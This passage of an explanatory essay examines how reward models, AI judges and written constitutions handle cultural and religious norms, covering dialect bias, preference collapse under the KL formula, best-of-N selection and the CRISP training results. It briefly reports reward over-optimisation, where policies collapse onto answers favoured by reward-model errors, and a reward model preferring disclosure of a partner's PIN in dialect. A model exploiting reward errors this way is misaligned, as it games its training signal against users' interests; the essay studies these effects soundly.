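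They trained their own small reward models on up to 106,000 preference pairs to see how much data it takes to overcome this. In the run with 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Qwen-based reward models still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

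Achievement and relationships come up, at least indirectly, in many ordinary conversations, so a large dataset offers many chances to correct a model's leanings about them. A norm that appears in one comparison in 500 would appear only 200 times in 100,000, and outsiders would make most of those judgements. The model's inherited ranking of answers about that norm would therefore probably last longer. This is an extrapolation, because Christian and colleagues tested broad values and mostly one-word answers, not advice about customs.

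Anything a reward model gets right about a mourning custom that its annotators never judged also comes largely from the same earlier training.

### A change of dialect

Preferences learned on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Mire and colleagues' study of African American Language found that accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points. The study is a good test because the wording of the answers changed while their content was supposed to stay the same.

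Mire and colleagues took 1,843 comparisons without computer code from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They translated the prompts and answers into African American Language using ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules, which speakers of the dialect had checked in earlier work. All 17 reward models were 1 to 7 points less accurate on the translations, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

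In one comparison, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the PIN as 1234. In a version translated into another dialect, which dropped the word "is" and the possessive ending, it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Annotators are unlikely to have rewarded giving out other people's PINs to speakers of one dialect. The model's preference for protecting privacy did not carry over when the grammar changed slightly.

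The researchers also compared each answer's score with that of its translation. On the RewardBench texts, all 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the user's prompt was in African American Language, so training a policy on these scores would push it towards answering such users in mainstream English.

But the reward models may have scored the translations lower because they sounded unnatural. In an earlier validation, raters gave the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mainly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test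 is conclusive.

One plausible cause is that the training data contains little African American Language. Mire and colleagues ran an automatic dialect classifier on the public preference datasets used to train 13 of the models. The average score for African American Language was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for text written by its speakers.

Nobody has established which dialect an assistant should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some speakers may want an assistant to understand their dialect without imitating it. A reward model that scores answers in standard English higher could match that wish by accident, without anyone having asked them.

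### Whose opinions score highly

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used opinion polls to compare seven open reward models with groups of people. The models scored each possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from American polls, and Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages that add up to 100. For example, three answers that score 2, 1 and 0 get 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared these percentages with the real answers from 60 groups defined by traits such as religion, income and politics.

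How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on which model was tested. On a similar test with PRISM's participants, the best match was 0.93 and the worst 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures partly reflect how widely a model spreads its scores. Doubling the scores in the example would change the percentages to 87%, 12% and 2% without changing the order of the answers. A model that gives every answer about the same score can look fairly close to any divided population.

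Ranking the groups by how closely the models matched their opinions is more informative, because the rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs. The models came closest to the opinions of people in the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people earning under $30,000 a year relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with strong political views poorly.

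These results don't measure how well reward models handle a group's customs. The polls ask about subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, so a reward model could match a religious group's political opinions and still give a high score to a response that recommends flowers for a shiva, where they aren't customary. The sample is also American, which leaves out most of the world's religious communities.

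Elle then tried telling the reward models whose opinion to reflect. Each poll question followed a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a question and answer about the person's identity. None of the three reliably helped, and most models matched the groups better without them. If current reward models behaved the same way, adding "the user is an observant Muslim" to the prompt would do little to raise the score of an answer that respects the fast.

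That condition is very uncertain. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and several of the models were small even by the standards of the time. Generative reward models can follow much more detailed instructions.

### How a principle becomes a score

Many developers now use AI judges alongside or instead of human annotators, and they often give the judge written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes this approach, using an AI judge for harmlessness and human annotators for helpfulness.

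The judge receives a conversation, two candidate answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Each principle is an instruction to choose, for instance, the less harmful or more ethical answer. A program reads the probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B" and uses them as the label. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward model's loss is lowest when its scores for the two answers differ by

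r_A − r_B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

From then on, the reward model scores new answers without seeing the principles, so it applies them only as far as it has learned the pattern of the judge's choices.

Judges that reasoned in writing before choosing tended to be almost certain of their verdicts. The researchers found that this made the trained assistant's answers more extreme, so they limited the judges' probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Even a verdict based on an excellent understanding of a custom could then produce a score difference of only ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

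Drawing principles at random also dilutes any single one. Suppose one of the 16 asks for the answer that better suits the customs of the people involved, and under that principle the judge gives the meal a probability of 0.9. Under each of the other 15 it gives the meal 0.35, because the lilies answer is warmer. The average is

(0.9 + 15 × 0.35) / 16 ≈ 0.38

The reward model still scores the lilies higher. Other principles can outweigh one about culture, just as a majority of annotators can outvote a small community.

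One principle in the constitution Anthropic published in 2023 was to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. This groups most of humanity into a single audience, including Tibetan Buddhists, Nigerian Pentecostals and Indonesian Muslims. The model judging the responses had to decide what such an audience would find offensive, using whatever it had learned about them in training.

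### What "be respectful" leaves to the judge

A principle gives the judge an aim but rarely specifies what would achieve it in a particular community. If the principle is "choose the more respectful answer", for example, the verdict on the question about shiva depends on whether the judge takes the custom into account, because both answers are respectful in tone.

Let k be the chance that it does. If it does, suppose it chooses the meal 95% of the time. If it doesn't, it goes by tone and chooses the meal 30% of the time. Then

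P(meal) = 0.95k + 0.30(1 − k)

The judge picks the meal 89% of the time when k is 0.9, but only 43% of the time when k is 0.2. It picks the meal more than half the time once k passes 0.31. Rewording the principle to "be very respectful" helps only if it makes the judge more likely to recall the custom.

More detailed instructions can do that:

| Instruction to the judge | What the judge still has to supply |
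|---|---|
| "Choose the more respectful answer." | That a custom matters here, and what the custom is |
| "Work out whose customs apply, recall them, then choose." | What the custom is |
| "Visitors to a shiva usually bring food, not flowers. Choose accordingly." | Whether this family follows the usual custom |

The middle instruction resembles the step-by-step prompts that helped in Miao, Zhu and Shwartz's experiment with measurement units. It takes one sentence and applies to every community, but it fails when the judge has learned nothing about the custom or has learned it wrongly. The last instruction works even then, but someone has to write it, and there are thousands of communities with many norms each.

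Principles can also lead a judge to prefer an answer that goes against a norm. For the footballer who is fasting for Ramadan, a judge told to minimise harm could reasonably prefer the answer that recommends water an hour before training, since exercising while dehydrated is risky. If the judge is told instead to help the user pursue his own goals, it should prefer an answer about eating before dawn or asking to train after sunset. Both principles are sensible, and the developer has to decide which takes priority.

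### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

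Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists a new default on following relevant social norms, the addition that matters most for community norms. OpenAI now defines care to include following social and professional norms and attending to the circumstances of the people affected. This default would give a judge a reason to prefer the meal to flowers, which an instruction only to be warm and helpful would not. The judge would still have to know that flowers are a poor choice during shiva.

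OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style and now wants style to depend more on what users prefer, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). That could help users whose communities value formality or indirectness, provided the model can infer their preferences.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because this would replace the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI also notes that a choice that seems harder in the moment may better serve someone's deeper commitments. Fasting is a clear example, so by this standard an assistant should help the footballer fast safely. It may mention the risks but shouldn't treat the fast as a problem to solve.

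Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for norms because examples are a natural way to supply what a general principle leaves out. For instance, a worked example on mourning might teach a judge more than another sentence about respect.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses, so it serves partly as instructions for a judge. The constitution relies more on explanation and judgement than on fixed rules.

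*Claude's constitution* discusses religion and culture mainly under the heading of pluralism. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be a presence that people of many religions, traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and that it should be wary of flattening the world's diversity. They also want Claude to be able to explain what a religious teaching means to believers without having to endorse or dispute it.

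Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves the detail to the record of human culture, history and practice that Claude encounters in training, which it describes as a far better ethical resource than anything Anthropic could write down. This is reasonable for a document that has to cover every subject, but the record is uneven. It covers the mourning customs of large, literate religions at length, while an Indigenous people's rule about who may tell a particular story may appear only in an outsider's account, or not at all.

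A written specification also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick notes that OpenAI says its models in use do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) measures such shortfalls by using a developer's own models to judge its models' answers against its written specification. This is a good way to catch models breaking rules they can recognise. If the assistant and the judge both get a norm wrong, however, the method would miss the error, and an answer recommending lilies would pass as respectful.

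### Principles from the public

One remedy is to let more people write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants proposed statements on Polis, an online platform for large discussions, and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the best-supported statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on principles Anthropic had written.

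About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that includes religion, and did about as well on mathematics and language understanding. As with other stereotype tests, a good result on BBQ doesn't show that a model can apply a community's customs.

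The way statements were selected makes it hard for a rare norm to appear. Polis sorts participants into a few opinion groups by how they vote. It then multiplies the groups' rates of agreement with each statement, which favours statements that have support in every group. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.72. If the rates are 95% and 30%, it scores 0.29, even though most participants may support it.

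This protects a large minority against a narrow majority but does little for a community too small to form its own opinion group. Muslims are around 1% of American adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about ten. A statement about the Ramadan fast would pass only if hundreds of other participants thought an AI should have a rule about it. General statements, such as that an AI should respect all religions, pass much more easily, but they leave the judge to supply the specific norm again.

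In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held discussions with four groups that have had little say in American technology: women, Latino people, African Americans and people of Southeast Asian origin. Participants talked about examples of a language model's answers, and the researchers drew rules from what they said.

Showing people actual answers can reveal norms that their community takes for granted. Few people asked for general rules would think to write that an assistant shouldn't suggest flowers for a shiva, but someone who has sat shiva would probably object at once to an answer that suggested lilies, and could explain why. Discussion also lets members disagree and add conditions, such as asking the family first.

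The drawback of these discussions is that each covers only a few answers and a few people. STELA's four groups are broad, and "Southeast Asian" alone includes Filipino Catholics, Thai Buddhists and Malay Muslims, who have different rules for funerals. AI companies have also met religious leaders, who know their traditions' rules well but may not speak for every member.

### Can a judge supply the missing norm?

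On the optimistic view, annotators no longer need to supply most norms, because an AI judge is trained on far more text about the world's customs than any group of annotators has read. Its judgments also don't suffer from fatigue, and one sentence of instruction can change how it handles every comparison. Some evidence for this view is that the Skywork reward model did well on CARB even though its training pairs were mostly about other subjects, although its scores may partly reflect surface cues.

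Judging an answer is also easier than writing one. In *CultureForest*, leading models were much better at picking the right answer from a list than at using the norm in their own answers, and comparing two answers is more like picking from a list. The meal answer mentions kosher food and advises against flowers, which gives the judge a cue to the custom. A judge might therefore correctly reward an answer that it would not have written itself. That advantage disappears if neither answer mentions the norm.

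The pessimistic view is that the judge applies the majority's picture of a community's norms rather than the norms themselves. Outsiders write most of the text about a small community, and they tend to describe the official rule or whatever they find striking, with less about exceptions and ordinary practice. A judge trained on such text might mark down an answer for not mentioning kosher food even when the user has explained that the family doesn't keep kosher.

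Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that leading models underestimate the differences between societies, which supports this worry. A judge with that fault would treat one society's norm as closer to other societies' norms than it is. General-purpose reward models fit the same pattern in CRISP, where they preferred polite but wrong answers.

Each view is probably right about some norms. Shiva is well documented, often by Jews writing for visitors, and the basic advice is simple. An AI judge prompted to consider customs should do better here than annotators who have never heard of shiva. For a custom that few people have written about, or one that varies from village to village, the same judge has little information to use, and its verdict may not show that it is guessing. Many norms fall in between. For example, anyone can look up fasting rules, but applying them to a diabetic teenager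 takes experience.

Human annotators and AI judges also make mistakes differently. If 30 out of 100 annotators know a custom, 30% of the judgements about it are informed, and a researcher who looks at the disagreements may find out why they occur. An AI judge that misunderstands the custom is likely to make the same mistake in nearly every comparison, so its labels look consistent and there is little disagreement to alert researchers. A single sentence in the judge's instructions can correct the mistake, but only after someone who knows the custom has seen the verdicts and objected.

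## What optimisation does to a gap

Users never see a reward model's scores. A mistaken score for an answer about shiva affects them only if a developer uses it to select answers or to train the policy. It is tempting to assume that the finished assistant then inherits the mistake. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The preference data contain too few competent judgements on a norm.
2. The reward model therefore fails to rank answers as the community would.
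3. Developers tune the policy on questions where the norm matters.
4. The tuning is strong enough to move the policy towards the highest-scoring answers.

The second premise sometimes fails, because a reward model can rank a norm correctly without being trained on it. The third and fourth premises can also fail. Even when all four hold, the damage depends on what kind of errors the reward model makes.

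### The formula for the tuned policy

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the known formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model:

P_tuned(answer) = P_start(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For any two answers Z cancels, which leaves

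odds of A over B after tuning = odds before tuning × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

In the earlier example of a community that supplied 5% of the annotators, the answer that broke its norm still scored 1.15 higher than the answer that followed it. If the starting model writes both equally often, the result depends heavily on β:

| Penalty weight β | Factor by which the odds shift | Share of answers that follow the norm |
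|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 314 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 98,700 | about 1 in 100,000 |

With β at 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' 76 to 24 split, though Xiao and colleagues point out that this also requires a starting model that favours neither view. With β at 0.1, the view that annotators chose 24% of the time almost disappears from the policy's answers.

Without a KL penalty, the tuned policy would always give the majority's answer, however small the majority. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They give the example of a 51–49 split, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.04. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the tuned policy would split about 60–40. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites their work as showing that collapse falls hardest on groups with little preference data. Collapse can also come from the starting model. If that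 model gives zero probability to suggesting bringing a meal, no reward can raise it, because tuning multiplies the starting probability by a reward factor.

A β of 0.1 isn't harsh or gentle in itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal policy matches the annotators' split. In their experiments this reduced the mismatch by 29% for one model and 41% for another, although the first model's text became less fluent by a standard measure. Matching the split would help with many matters of taste, but for a mourning custom the model would still give the wrong advice in 76% of conversations.

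### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

**The reward is the same whether or not an answer follows the norm.** If two answers have the same reward, the factor is e^0, or 1, so tuning leaves their relative odds, and therefore the gap, unchanged. A starting model that suggests lilies four times as often as a meal will still do so after tuning.

A reward model that gives a custom no weight can still score the two answers differently. In the earlier example with three features, the lilies answer scored 0.4 higher than the meal answer because it was warmer. At β = 0.1, that difference would cut the meal answer's share from half to under 2%. The policy could also learn to recommend a meal in equally warm words, which would remove the difference. The risk is greater for norms that conflict with a quality the model rewards, so a community that values brief, formal condolences would do worse than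 one whose customs fit easily into a warm paragraph.

**The reward opposes the norm.** Here tuning multiplies the error, as in the table above. Best-of-N sampling can increase it just as much. Suppose the reward model scores every answer that suggests lilies above every answer that suggests the meal, and the language model writes both equally often. A user who gets the best of 16 answers sees the meal only when all 16 suggest it, which happens once in 65,536 cases.

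Real reward models sometimes favour answers that go against a norm, as they did with the German farewell gift. Yuan and colleagues used that case to illustrate their triplet test of appropriate, generic and opposite answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, helped construct triplets for 100 scenarios, and the researchers kept the 71 in which it also ranked the answers in the intended order. The general-purpose reward models therefore made their mistakes on relatively clear cases. A policy tuned on their scores for the farewell would learn to recommend putting the gift aside.

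**The reward model is mostly right but occasionally makes large errors.** Suppose one answer in 50 invents a custom, and the reward model scores every such answer above all the others. A user who gets a single random answer sees an invented custom 2% of the time. If the system instead generates 16 answers and returns the highest-scoring one, this rises to 28% (1 − 0.98^16), and with 100 answers it rises to 87%. With selection this strong, how accurately the reward model scores the other answers hardly matters.

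This is called over-optimisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where a policy trained without a penalty can collapse onto a few answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

If a reward model's errors were random, so that it overrated good and bad answers equally often, choosing its highest-scoring answer would help less than it should, but that answer would on average be no worse than one picked at random. So when the chosen answers do worse than random picks on a test, the reward model must be rewarding something that lowers the test score.

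### Whether the reward reaches the policy

The formula gives the end point of perfect training, but real training may stop well short of it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models through each stage of training and used 550 questions from PRISM to measure how often they supported, opposed or stayed neutral on topics such as immigration and abortion.

The largest changes came early, when the models learned from example answers. In one model, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points at that stage. Later training on two popular preference datasets usually had a smaller effect. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets differed in length, tone and style, but rarely in the position they took, so the reward barely depended on it.

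Bhatia and colleagues slightly understate the later changes when they describe them as minimal. In one set of runs, the share of answers supporting action on climate change rose by 20 percentage points with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 27 with another method.

Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. PPO still hardly moved one model's support for immigration, whichever side they labelled as chosen. They attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller β allowed larger shifts. DPO raised support by 53 points when the data favoured it. When the data favoured opposition, which the starting model rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it.

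Training may therefore never approach the predicted limit of 1 in 100,000. If customs behave like political positions, which nobody has shown, gaps in the example answers could also matter more than gaps in the preference data.

An older paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), found that Starling, an open chat model from 2023, did not pick up its reward model's bias at all during tuning. Ryan, Held and Yang used the reward model to score 181 countries as answers to 554 opinion questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries. For countries that also appeared in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, the correlation between its ranking and the poll's was 0.93.

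The language model tuned with those scores didn't reproduce that ranking. Its ranking resembled those of other models built on the same base model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects the tuning questions don't cover. Weak training of the kind Bhatia and colleagues observed could also explain the result.

In the same way, a bad reward may have little effect on how the policy handles a rare norm. If almost none of the tuning questions concern mourning, the policy will probably keep most of the starting model's behaviour on the subject, which helps only if that behaviour was right. Behaviour learned from other questions, such as giving warm, general advice, could still spread to answers about mourning.

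### Uneven effects in 2024

Ryan and colleagues also studied how the whole process of turning a language model into an assistant affected different groups of people. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, which are now mainly of historical interest.

In one task, the models read a conversation from a guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before tuning, they did about equally badly for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Tuning helped all three groups, but by different amounts. In one Mistral model, tuning on example answers raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.

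After tuning, all the models' opinions also moved closer to American survey answers relative to those from Jordan, China and Nigeria. For Llama 2, the difference between its agreement with Americans and with Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. There was no similar change relative to Germany or Australia.

Tuning improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, even though the developers were trying to build English assistants. Ryan and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to non-English text in the training data, since 13% of one supposedly English training set was in other languages. That set had only 71 Bengali examples, and every tuned model got worse at answering questions in Bengali.

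Most of these changes came from the example answers, and preference tuning added little, so the changes are weak evidence about preference data. They do show that a group can fall behind other groups while its own results improve.

### Choosing the best of 16

*CRISP*, published in September 2026, gives the most direct evidence on how optimisation affects cultural norms. In its first experiment, six language models each wrote 16 answers to every question, and a reward model picked one. Yuan and colleagues compared their own cultural reward models with seven general-purpose ones.

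They used two tests. NormCompass, which they built themselves, has 222 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol marks the recommended action from 1 to 5. *CultureForest* checks each answer against three norms and gives a score between −100 and 100. Yuan and colleagues used 1,870 of its open-ended questions. A selection of the results:

| How the answer was selected | NormCompass, best of 16 | CultureForest, best of 8 | CultureForest, best of 16 |
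|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.60 | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| Skywork V2, 4 billion | 3.71 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 3.83 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| QRM, 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| CRISP, 4 billion | 3.92 | 59.5 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than random selection, scoring between 54.5 and 56.2 when choosing from 16 answers. Each also did worse with 16 answers than with 8. Random errors would not produce this pattern, so the models must be favouring something that lowers CultureForest scores. The seven aren't independent, since three belong to the same Skywork V2 family.

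The effect is small, at most 2.5 points on a 200-point scale. If these reward models consistently favoured answers that violate the norms, using them to choose from 16 answers would have made the results much worse. On NormCompass, the same models did as well as random selection or better.

### Training on a general reward

In the second experiment, Yuan and colleagues used the rewards to train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the effects were much larger. For each question, the policy writes eight answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

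That division matters when a reward model gives nearly the same score to answers that follow a norm and answers that break it. Suppose seven answers score 0.50 and one scores 0.51. The algorithm pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring answer exactly as hard as if it had scored 0.90. A tiny but consistent preference can therefore have a large effect.

The results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, were:

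| Reward used in training | NormCompass | CultureForest | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.27 | 56.2 | 73.1 |
| Skywork V2, a general reward | 3.52 | 24.0 | 76.7 |
| CuSiR, an AI judge's reward | 3.08 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 | 80.2 |

Training on the general Skywork reward cut the CultureForest score by more than half, and the score kept falling as training went on. When Yuan and colleagues counted only valid outputs, the score still fell from 56.7 to 24.3, so badly formatted answers, which count as zero, don't explain the drop. The same reward also lowered the scores of two other policies, Qwen3-8B from 60.1 to 29.4 and a DeepSeek model from 39.9 to 31.9.

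By contrast, Skywork training raised Qwen3-4B's scores on the other two tests, NormCompass and CulShield (a set of yes-or-no questions about cultural knowledge). The NormCompass gain was 0.24 overall but 0.15 among valid answers, so part of it came from better formatting. Qwen3-8B's NormCompass score fell slightly, but all three policies improved on CulShield, so the training had not erased their cultural knowledge.

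This case is also unusual because every training question was about a culture. Training ran for 880 steps of four questions each, about one pass through the 3,521 training scenarios. Such questions are rare in ordinary tuning, so a general reward would have fewer chances to change how a policy handles them.

### Vague answers or wrong ones?

A drop of 32 points could mean that the policy started recommending the wrong things or that it stopped mentioning customs, because CultureForest penalises both. Following a norm earns 1 point, breaking it loses 1 point, and staying neutral loses half a point. Norms that people may sometimes break count for half as much. The score is the average, scaled so that following every norm gives 100. An assistant that stayed neutral on every norm would score −50.

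If violations are close to zero, a score of 56.2 means about 29% of verdicts were neutral, and a score of 24.0 means about 51% were. Violations alone would produce the same fall if the policy went from breaking almost no norms to breaking about 16% of them.

The first explanation fits *CultureForest*'s own results better. None of the 11 models whose results it breaks down by verdict violated more than 1.5% of norms, even though one has only 0.8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 26.8, was neutral on 45 to 50% of norms. The Skywork-trained policy probably fell to a similar score by saying less about customs, which would make omission its main fault. For example, if a user asked about shiva, the answer "offer your condolences and ask how you can help" would be neutral on the custom of bringing food.

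It would also help explain why the tests give different results. NormCompass scores an answer on whether it handles one decisive norm, while CultureForest scores it on three. An answer that handles one custom well and ignores the other two could get full marks on NormCompass and about zero on CultureForest.

In the triplet test, however, general reward models were quite good at ranking appropriate answers above generic ones, so it isn't obvious why training on such a model would produce generic answers. Counts of how many of the trained policies' answers followed, broke or ignored the norms would settle the question, but Yuan and colleagues don't publish them.

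The CuSiR reward combined separate AI-judged scores for culture, social behaviour and politeness. The culture judge had access to the correct norm, yet the CultureForest score fell just as far. Missing knowledge of the norm therefore can't fully explain the drop, and something else about these rewards, perhaps a bias towards short or safe answers, may have caused much of it.

### How far to trust the tests

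AI models gave most of the verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the scores used to train the CRISP reward model and also marks NormCompass, so CRISP has an advantage on that test. The CultureForest result is more independent because a different model marks it, although two of CRISP's authors also worked on CultureForest. In checks on models it hadn't been trained on, the CultureForest marker agreed with human labels 81 to 86% of the time. Nobody has reported such a check for policies trained on Skywork or CuSiR.

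People checked GPT-5.6 Sol's marks on 100 answers, and agreement was good. But both the people and GPT were given the official norm, so their agreement shows that they applied it in the same way. It is little evidence about whether people in that culture follow the norm.

Most of the 19 cultures are whole countries, and all the NormCompass norms come from an earlier benchmark, NormAd. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of a version of NormAd, finds that naming only a country doesn't give enough information to settle the answer. Yuan and colleagues' scenarios add details such as the occasion and the relationship between the people, but still test a single norm for each situation. An answer that suits a German office where people take their presents home unopened would therefore lose marks.

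Even the culture-specific reward made some answers worse. Yuan and colleagues grouped the questions by how well the original policy had recognised the norm. Among valid answers, CRISP training raised the average mark from 2.29 to 3.17 where the policy had missed the norm, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.44 where the policy had recognised it clearly. Some of that drop is probably chance, because a group selected for good answers will usually do a little worse the next time. With an extra reward for basing the answer on the relevant norm, the mark fell only to 4.63.

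### Can users simply ask?

One could object that none of this matters much, because the knowledge survives training and a user can ask for it. The CulShield scores support the claim that the knowledge survives. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) supports both claims. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

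One study tested seven models on questions about names, cities and customs, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on English questions that named the country than on local-language questions without that sentence, and in one case 68 points higher. A single local word, such as the name of a dish, closed most of the gap. The word "shiva" in a question should have a similar effect.

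Adding the country as context also made stories written by five models more alike, and an AI judge found them more stereotyped. Similarly, a user who asks for Jewish advice may get the most familiar version of Judaism, even if the family in question practises a different one.

Prompting also doesn't draw out everything a model knows. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports further gains from adjusting a model's internal activity in addition to using an explicit cultural prompt. In *CultureForest*, putting the three relevant norms into the prompt helped every model judge behaviour, but the gains levelled off as models grew larger. For the larger models, the remaining difficulty was applying the norms they had been given.

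Tuning can weaken the ability that the objection relies on. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) finds that current training methods can make models less responsive to information in the prompt about what kind of answer to give and narrow the range of answers they produce.

The formula shows that a prompt has to change the reward as well as the starting odds. Suppose that adding "follow Jewish custom" makes the starting model write the meal answer a hundred times as often as the lilies answer. If the reward model still scores the lilies answer 1.15 higher, then at β = 0.1 the fully tuned policy will write it almost a thousand times as often as the meal answer. In Elle's tests of older reward models, stating whose views to reflect seldom helped, although newer models may do better.

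Finally, users can only ask about a custom if they know it exists. The footballer who is fasting can say so, and he will notice the mistake if the assistant suggests a drink before training. Someone who writes only that a colleague's father has died, and asks where to order flowers, has given the assistant no reason to think of shiva and will not notice that the advice about food is missing.

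## Religious practice

Religious norms are hard to cover partly because a question can depend on one without mentioning religion, as when someone asks where to order flowers for a bereaved colleague. They also govern both actions and beliefs, and the recognised authorities who rule on them often disagree.

### Rules, authorities and schools

Scriptures may not be enough for a model to learn a religion. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the anthropologist Webb Keane, who objects to the conventional view of religion as "a rule book". He ties that view to religions with a central scripture, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and warns that it distorts faiths whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

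Even in those three religions, scripture leaves out much of the practice. The Hebrew Bible, for example, contains no instruction to bring food to a shiva, and no guidance for visitors whose own kitchens aren't kosher. People learn such things from relatives and neighbours.

The names of religions can also mislead. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, told Fauria that people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism didn't recognise them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. A developer who reserves fifty places for Hindu annotators may therefore recruit people with quite different funeral customs.

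Many religions also have authorities who state what the norm is. A Catholic can look up what the Church teaches about cremation, and an observant Jew can ask her rabbi, whereas no official decides whether Germans should open a farewell gift in front of their colleagues. A believer may prefer an answer that she accepts is wrong by the standards of her religion, but a preference dataset records only her choice.

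Religious authorities don't always agree, and often don't expect to. Most Hanafi scholars forbid eating lobster, while most scholars of the other three Sunni schools of law allow it, and each side generally accepts the other's position as legitimate. If a developer combines preference data from followers of all four schools, the reward model will learn the larger group's rule and score answers that follow the other rule as mistakes.

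### How often assistants mention religion

Wingate and colleagues released the AllFaith benchmark in May 2026 to measure what they call omissive bias, a systematic failure to raise relevant perspectives. The bias is a pattern across many answers, so a single secular answer is weak evidence of it. In informal trials, assistants often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a priest or imam, and they suggested meditation but not prayer.

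The idea draws on media studies, where George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in 1976 that appearing in the media signals that a group exists socially, so leaving the group out amounts to erasing it.

Of the benchmark's 150 everyday ethical questions, 109 came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Language models filtered about 1.2 million candidates, removing those with religious wording and keeping those for which a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion. The other 41 came from religious sources, 26 of them from Latter-day Saint materials and the rest from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish institutions. None came from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisations.

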